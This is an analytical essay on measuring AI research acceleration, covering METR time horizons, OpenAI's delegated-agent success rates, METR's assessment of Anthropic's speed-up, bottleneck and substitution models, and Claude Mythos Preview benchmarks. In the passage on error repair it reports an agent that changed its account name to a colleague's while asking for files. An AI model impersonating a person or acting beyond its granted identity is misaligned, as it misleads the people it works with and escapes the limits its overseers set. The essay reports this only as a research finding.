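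Those agents used models from 2024. METR later included the seven problems among the eight-hour tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is a work week. On the curve from the earlier examples, a model with that horizon would succeed at an eight-hour task about 80% of the time. Problems of this length are no longer very useful for comparing the best models. In late 2025, Anthropic was already describing its own tests of AI research as close to saturation.

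OpenAI lists four tests of AI self-improvement in its documentation for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, the model must reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made. The others use 30 machine-learning competitions, ten of the PaperBench papers, and questions about technical problems that had delayed OpenAI's projects. The last test comes closest to the work that matters for the threshold, although someone had already noticed each problem and found its cause.

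The ability to choose research ideas is harder to test, but Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues that did so. AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases they beat human experts. A researcher who isn't given a list of ideas also has to produce them, as the evaluation-design task used by Kinniment and colleagues requires. On that task, the models' designs were still not good enough for METR's staff to use.

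### Programmers' speed and their impressions of it

A benchmark gain may also fail to make anyone more productive. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR measured how AI affected the working time of 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

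The best model available to the developers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. A model can evidently complete hour-long tasks in a test and still slow down people who know their own code, because they have to write instructions, wait, and check or repair the result.

In new data that METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited programmers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because 30 to 50% of participants had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI, so the trial was missing the tasks on which AI helped most.

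This problem gets worse as AI improves, and surveys are a poor replacement for a trial. Heavy users of Anthropic's models reported a median doubling of their productivity in late 2025, but the programmers in METR's first trial had been wrong even about whether AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers.

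### Delegated work inside OpenAI

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a study of how its researchers use coding agents. It tracks inputs such as agent use, and outputs such as lines of code, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the ECI. The most useful part for judging research ability is the record of how often agents succeed at tasks researchers give them.

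OpenAI explained the basic method in September. An AI agent reads the records of a task, judges whether the work succeeded, and estimates how long a person would have needed. The results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may raise or lower the success rate depending on whether failures are harder to recognize than successes. OpenAI updated the method for the November study, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

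EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four human hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Both gains are about 22 points, but the odds of success grew more for the longer tasks (3.6-fold) than for the shorter ones (2.9-fold).

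Success varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% of these code-writing tasks as failures. That overstates the problem, because the 75% also includes any tasks that agents finished after a correction. In the earlier study, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If exactly half of the successful tasks in October did, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would imply a total success rate of 70%.

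OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to a change in capability. For example, if half of the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the average success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of the tasks, the average would rise to 68% even if the agents had not improved.

There is some evidence for such a shift. OpenAI reported in September that agents' work on monitoring runs and on technical help had grown notably since January. But it also found that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this second effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. We cannot tell from the published figures which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by giving each new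 model the same sample of old tasks.

The success rates also don't measure work that researchers keep for themselves. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what agents produced in August, and people decided which results to pursue. OpenAI nevertheless announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A 35% rate of unassisted success on tasks of less than a day fits that claim only because the definition allows for supervision.

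Other measures in the study are harder to connect to research ability. The median researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September, but OpenAI notes that the rise may reflect more expensive models or changes in how agents work. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. But the question was hypothetical, and the answers have the same weakness as programmers' estimates of their own speed.

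### Benchmark horizons and company horizons

Naam uses OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google, to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly wrong. The 80% horizons in the companies' own work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, and he calculates that the horizons implied by their ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios rise to 133 and 177 when he uses the estimated frontier on 1 September instead of matching the models. He also argues that the gap is growing.

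We can check the figure for OpenAI from the published success rates. If we treat the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range) and draw METR's curve through the two points, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 hours |
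| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The last figure agrees with Naam's, but it is much less certain than the 50% horizon because it relies on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than the two groups cover.

The result depends heavily on whether the 50% or 80% horizon is used. The 80% horizon rose by only about a third in seven months, which supports Naam's view that real work is improving slowly. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's tasks. The gap is also smaller at 50%. METR's work week is 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, a little over half of Naam's ratio.

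One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that the ECI may not be the right measure. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues found, the index would have to be off by 0.95 units to explain a ratio of 33, and that is almost the whole distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A similar gap also appears without the index. On the earlier curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about eight hours, which is 30 times as long as 16 minutes. The conversion from ECI scores is therefore not the main source of the gap.

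Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of other developers. This would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own work. It could affect the ratio of 133, where the benchmark side represents the best models from any developer, and any conclusion about the whole industry.

The third objection, that some of the tasks are impossible, is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent to fix something it can't access, or to make an unworkable idea work. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, no agent can succeed more than 85% of the time. On a curve with the slope used earlier, this would shorten the 80% horizon by four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, so a modest number of impossible tasks in real work could explain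 much of the difference between a gap of 33 and one of 18.

The difference in speed between METR's contractors and its own engineers may explain much of the rest. The largest difference, 18-fold, would explain the whole 50% gap if OpenAI's estimates refer to experienced staff. Nobody has measured how the difference changes on longer tasks.

The choice of which tasks to delegate could bias the comparison in either direction. If researchers keep the work they expect agents to fail at, the company's horizon would look longer than it is across all research tasks, and the true gap would be wider than Naam found. If they keep the easy work because explaining it takes longer than doing it, the true gap would be narrower. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it chooses tasks that a program can usually score, which Naam rightly calls a selection bias too.

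His comparison is strong evidence that an eight-hour benchmark horizon doesn't show an agent can be left alone with eight hours of a company's research. It is weaker evidence that the trend in benchmarks is wrong, because the gap depends so much on the chosen success rate and on whose working time is the standard. For the same reason, dividing the next model's horizon by 33 would not reliably predict its performance at OpenAI.

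### Mathematical results

A model that is unreliable on routine work can still produce important results. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, two equilateral triangles with sides one unit long that share a side have four corners and five such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. *Milestone*, OpenAI's list of its major research results, records that one of the company's models disproved this conjecture in May 2026.

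Zhang and colleagues use a scale for claims about automated research whose top level is an advance in science. Most benchmarks show only that an output is correct, which is a lower level. A disproof of a central conjecture reaches the top level, and no benchmark score is needed to infer that.

The result is compatible with a 25% success rate on code for running models, because a company needs nearly every piece of such code to work but needs only one correct proof. Even with a 1% chance of success per attempt, 500 independent attempts would almost certainly produce a correct proof, and experts or a proof checker could recognize it. Average reliability can therefore be a poor guide to the best result a model will produce.

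Several features of this case limit what it implies about research on AI. Erdős had chosen the question, and generations of mathematicians had confirmed that it was worth answering. An idea for training a model may require weeks of computing before anyone knows whether it works, so trying 500 ideas takes far more computing than trying 500 proofs. Successes also attract more attention than failures, and we cannot estimate a success rate without knowing how many problems were attempted. The disproof is good evidence that AI can produce new knowledge in a field where checking is reliable, but it does not show that the same model could decide which experiments an AI company should use its chips for.

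### The pace of progress at Anthropic

One can also look at whether a company that uses AI heavily is making faster progress, instead of testing individual research skills. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

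METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is the team's judgment, not a confidence interval.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier one of about 15. Other reasonable choices of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

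When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. The trend therefore has most of the weaknesses of any capability index, and it covers only tasks with clear answers.

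Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 units a year, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 rather than 2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought that other non-AI factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the acceleration so far comes mainly from AI that assists people.

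A dispute about OpenAI shows how hard it is to assign such causes. Cotra and colleagues at METR had found that OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling about seven times as fast as before. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that ordinary human research could explain this, because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then combined the ideas accumulated over that time in a new model in about March 2026. Such a backlog produces fast progress only until the ideas run out. At Anthropic, METR could look for similar explanations in internal records, so its judgment on AI's share deserves more weight than an outsider's guess from a chart.

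Readers cannot check that judgment, however. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

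There are still some reasons to trust the conclusion. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also does not seem to have been looking for this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

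Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration were also close to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version that METR read. The public version put the acceleration below two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no available measurement could have distinguished 1.97 from 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning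 threshold.

Others dispute the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that METR's data rule out a single jump followed by growth at the old pace, because the scores of unreleased models continue to climb faster than the old trend. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores made such a jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. That might happen if Anthropic had built a larger model, with no lasting change in the speed of research.

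dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. The factor is 1.69 if the change in slope begins ten weeks after Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to make use of the model. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the earlier speed only recently. dprkay also acknowledges that the scores are so uncertain that the whole pattern could be noise, and that hiring may have contributed, since two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it.

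The AECI data alone include too few models to distinguish a single steeper line from a jump with a smaller change in slope. On METR's line, Anthropic's best model should gain about 29 points over the next year, compared with about 25 on dprkay's if there is no second jump. That difference is only slightly larger than the uncertainty Epoch AI reports for some individual models. The two readings differ more in what they imply about causes, because a jump that came from building a larger model would leave less of the past year's gain to attribute to AI research assistance.

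## Whether returns to a gain are constant, diminishing or increasing

A forecast that Anthropic's best model will gain 25 or 29 points next year is useful only if we know how much more the model will be able to do as a result. People who disagree about this often plot different quantities, and they can both be right about the same models. One person may see diminishing returns in benchmark scores plotted against computing power, while another sees increasing returns in the length of tasks that models complete.

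### Score, capability and effect

Money spent on training affects the world through at least three relationships. More computing power raises benchmark scores, higher scores reflect more capability, and capability has effects. Returns can be constant in one of these relationships and diminishing or increasing in another.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured how scores depend on computing power. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and found that accuracy on twelve popular benchmarks roughly follows

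−ln Q = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α (alpha) are constants that differ between benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, Q is adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. When fitted to smaller training runs, the formula predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger to within about two percentage points on average.

Suppose that A is 3 and that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, which makes α about 0.3:

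| Training compute | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | – |
| 10 | 22.3% | 17.3 points |
| 100 | 47.2% | 24.9 points |
| 1,000 | 68.7% | 21.5 points |
| 10,000 | 82.9% | 14.2 points |

The gain from each tenfold increase in compute rises until the score reaches about 37% and then falls. The gain per unit of compute falls throughout the table, because the 24.9-point gain took 90 units and the 17.3-point gain before it took only 9. The formula covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning.

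The overall return is the product of the three slopes. If extra capability has no effect because something else is holding up the work, the return is zero, however steeply the scores are rising.

### Long chains of steps

The usual argument for increasing returns concerns long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, then a model completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The length it completes half the time is

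H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

If a model must get every step of a task right and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 95% adds about 7 steps to the length of task it can complete half the time. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% adds about 69. Both gains halve the error rate, and each halving roughly doubles the length. Returns therefore increase when measured in steps per percentage point, but are roughly constant when measured in doublings of length per halving of the error rate.

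Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and used it to calculate how accuracy per step must rise for task length to double at regular intervals. Starting from one step, accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Scores on a benchmark made of single steps would therefore appear to level off while task length grew exponentially.

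One experiment used a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and must keep a running total as the words come in one at a time. All but the smallest models almost always got the first step right. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones whose first steps were about as accurate, so a one-step test would have missed most of the difference between them.

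Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The figure was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.990% and Claude's 99.948%. No ordinary benchmark could detect a difference of 0.04 percentage points, but it would make GPT-5's chain five times as long as Claude's. The task is artificial, since a very short program could do the sums perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

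### Whether errors are independent

The size of these returns depends on the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a similar assumption explained METR's early results fairly well. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human working time. It therefore has a half-life, meaning that its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR measured about 15.

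In February 2026, Ord changed his mind about whether an AI agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. He explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis had fitted a curve with an extra parameter for whether the rate changes, and for every model the rate seemed to fall as the task went on. If so, an agent that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

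*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow from the curve. Suppose that the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The success rate drops by 28% over the first hour of task length but by only 10% between four hours and five, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks.

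To see what happens within a task, Zhao gave the model Qwen3-8B a chain of 24 simple calculations and a chain of 48 that began with the same 24. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) of the short chain and 573 of 800 (72%) of the long one. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, at least 76% of the long runs should have had all 48 steps right, but fewer than that had even the first 24 right. Most of the difference between the short and long chains came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, from a different developer, also did worse on the shared steps in the long chain.

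Results from more realistic tasks are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The average across all ten models in the study fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the 34% expected from the same calculation, so some agents evidently do better on long tasks than independent errors would imply.

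*Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfalls to early mistakes that agents persist in. But in the same paper, GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% on very long ones. No mistake could have carried over from an earlier subtask in those runs, so this looks more like Zhao's result, where the same steps became harder inside a longer task.

Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into a model's history, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reason before answering were unaffected. The effect doesn't change the outcome of a task that a single mistake ruins, because the later mistakes come after the task has already failed. It matters in ordinary work, where an agent could still notice and repair a small error.

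Models can also complete longer tasks by fixing their mistakes. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes half of those mistakes in time, it can complete about 138 steps instead of 69, the same as if its accuracy had risen to 99.5%. If it fixes nine out of ten, it can complete almost 700.

Agents seem to have a lot of room to get better at repairing their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to ask a colleague where some files were. It changed its account name to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. They also had an AI model analyze 95 failed runs of other systems. The error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those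 cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents repair their mistakes.

As an alternative to the chain model, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that models usually fail a long task at its hardest part, and that longer tasks are more likely to contain a very hard part. The chance of success is then m/(m + n), where m is the model's ability and n is the task's length. This formula predicts that a model will succeed at 33% of tasks twice as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long, compared with 25% and 6% in Ord's original model. It fits METR's data about as well as Ord's model does. Ord replied that he saw the constant failure rate as a first approximation that others would eventually improve on.

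The two accounts differ on which gains matter. A small gain in routine accuracy is very valuable if chains of routine steps cause most failures, but worth almost nothing if the hardest part of a task causes them. In the second case, a developer has to improve the model at the hard parts.

### Bottlenecks

Increasing returns in the length of tasks can still have diminishing effects on the work as a whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by

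speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work automated | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | no limit |

When AI does 60% of the work, going from ten times as fast to instant raises the overall speedup only from 2.2 times to 2.5 times. Extending AI from 60% to 90% of the work at the tenfold speed raises it from 2.2 times to 5.3 times. Making AI faster at the work it already does therefore has diminishing returns, while extending it to more of the work has increasing returns. If AI already does most of a research team's programming, a further gain on a programming benchmark will probably speed up the research less than a smaller gain in choosing experiments.

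Making AI faster at its tasks also helps more when AI does a larger share of the work. Going from ten to a hundred times as fast on those tasks adds 0.3 to the overall speedup multiple when AI does 60% of the work, and 3.9 when it does 90%. Economists call tasks complements when improving one raises the value of improving another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study an extreme case in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply. Suppose a product depends on five tasks and AI raises the quality of one from 0.5 to 1. The product's quality rises by 0.03 if the other four tasks are each at 0.5, and by 0.33 if they are each at 0.9.

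*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases a model of this kind on the history of American automation. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), that model projects output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100.

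That forecast depends on how quickly the share of work that AI can do grows. The formula that predicts modest gains from partial automation also predicts a sharp acceleration as automation nears completion. If AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster, raising that share from 90% to 100% increases the overall speedup from about 9 times to 100 times. History is a good guide if AI spreads from task to task as slowly as earlier machines did. The rapid gains of 2026 are a reason to doubt that it will spread that slowly, at least in AI research, although AI's judgment still lags behind.

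The formula also assumes a fixed mix of tasks. In practice, researchers can do more of whatever tasks have become quick, for example by running a hundred simulations instead of carefully choosing one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows for some of this substitution. Under its central estimate of how well research tasks can replace one another, automating 60% of them so that they take no time could multiply research output by up to 10.5, compared with 2.5 for a fixed mix. Bottlenecks still limit the gain, but the limit may be several times higher than the simple formula implies.

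Weak links make some harms easier to cause. Jones points out that an attacker has to break only one link in a chain to do great damage. An AI system that is superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might help someone hack the financial system even while adding little to economic growth.

### Thresholds of usefulness

Capability can also rise for a long time without any effect, because people start using a system only when it benefits them. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and instructing an AI agent and checking its work takes 15. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the failed task themselves, the expected time is 15 + 60(1 − p) minutes, where p is the agent's success rate. Delegation saves time only when p is above 25%.

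If failures go unnoticed and each takes ten hours to fix, the expected time is 15 + 600(1 − p) minutes, and delegation saves time only when the success rate p is above 92.5%. Improving from 50% to 90% therefore saves no time. At 95%, delegation saves 15 minutes per task, and at 99% it saves 39 minutes. One contributor to the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, likewise says that users need high reliability when success is hard to verify or failure has serious consequences, as in military operations.

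We know little about when models will cross the higher thresholds. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes on Ord's original curve, 12 minutes on METR's, and about two minutes on the curve with a falling failure rate, if that curve uses the typical value for AI models. We cannot tell from the data which curve is right, and Ord calls horizons at 99% deeply uncertain.

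Some thresholds require several improvements together. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate a bundle of tasks at once, even if the quality of automation improves smoothly. If an agent writes a report in a minute but a person needs a day to check it, improving the writing saves no time until checking becomes faster too. Across an economy, jumps in benefit partly even out because different uses have different thresholds. A sudden change is more likely where many tasks depend on the same missing ability.

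### Whether computing power can replace research labor

AI research needs thinking, which AI systems can increasingly supply, and chips to run experiments on. If the supply of thinking grew greatly but the chips stayed the same, the speedup would depend on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, a large supply of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits how fast research can go.

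Suppose both inputs start at 1 and count equally, and AI multiplies the thinking by 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, research output rises to

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

This is the bottleneck formula again, with half of the work automated. With an elasticity of 2, output rises to

(0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. In the simplest analysis, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing and labor replace each other easily.

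But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at nearly full scale needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu used the number of such experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

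The data are too weak to decide between these results. There are 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and many of the wages and prices are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the lower estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

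The answer probably also depends on the kind of research. An idea that researchers can test on a small model needs few chips, and better thinking can reduce the number of tests. If an idea works only at full scale, testing it requires an expensive full-scale run. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed doesn't show whether returns are constant, diminishing or increasing, because nobody held the company's chips and staff constant.

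### What the estimates for AI research show

The question with the highest stakes is whether AI progress could keep accelerating without additional chips or human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, this depends on capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on those tasks. Sustained acceleration requires gains in both, because the remaining human tasks limit progress if only efficiency rises, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability rises.

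For each quantity, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of doublings that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort. For efficiency, he divides its yearly growth by the growth of research staff, both on a logarithmic scale:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Progress speeds up when the return is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1, although each round still adds something even then. For capability, he finds a return of 3.45. He measures how quickly the human share of the work becomes less of a limit on research, using the growth of METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths.

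Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of runaway progress. Other published estimates of the return to research on software also have central values both below and above 1, from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

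Knowing exactly how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of it. This is because the capability return is usually high enough already, and the efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of the model's draws. If the model is right, even a large gain in time horizons, the best-known measure of autonomy, is weak evidence about whether progress would sustain itself.

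The model assumes an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, although METR found that GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. It also assumes METR's tasks are representative of AI research, which probably overstates capability, because few of them require judgment. Finally, it leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, progress could stall even with both returns above 1.

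Trends over time are a poor substitute for such estimates, because spending, staff and computing power were all growing too. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of computing budgets and became harder to expand. By November 2026, the reported doubling time was still about 3.6 months, which counts against an early plateau but doesn't measure returns. According to the same post, computing power and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year before 2024, which looks like constant returns. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the faster growth since then. A better training method changes the results at every level of computing power, so we cannot use that speed-up to predict what more computing power would bring with the method unchanged.

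Better data could separate these possibilities. Zhao recommends testing whether errors build up by recording whether an agent is still on track at fixed checkpoints and by giving it the same task at two lengths. METR's data include several runs per task but no task at two lengths. To track efficiency, developers could publish how much computing power each new model needs to reach the same score on a fixed set of research tasks. Tadepalli's main figure comes from a few open models answering science questions.

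Measuring breadth requires a list of everything researchers do, with how long each activity takes and how much of it AI can handle. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated each one, but Tadepalli notes that it has published only totals. To learn whether more thinking can substitute for computing power, a company could randomly assign similar teams different amounts of computing power and different numbers of AI agents. If teams with twice as many agents but the same computing power produced hardly any additional useful results, experiments would be the bottleneck.

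## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Only selected partners could use it, to make important software more secure. Most of the public evidence about the model therefore came from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reported its own tests. The comparison is with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and with the better of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

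| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 80.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 75.1% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 40.0% | 56.8% | 44.4% |
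| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% |

### What the tests measured

These benchmarks all consist of well-specified tasks, so high scores are good evidence that a model can do such tasks but weak evidence that it can decide what is worth doing.

Anthropic had also used a set of automated AI research tasks, such as making the training of a language model run faster, to rule out dangerous research ability. A model that failed them probably lacked something that research requires. Mythos Preview did so well that Anthropic no longer considered them informative for this purpose. The high scores don't prove that the model could do research, because the tasks cover only part of what a researcher needs.

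### Noise, memorization and test conditions

The gain in software repair is too large to be due to chance. On SWE-bench Verified it was 13.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.1 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

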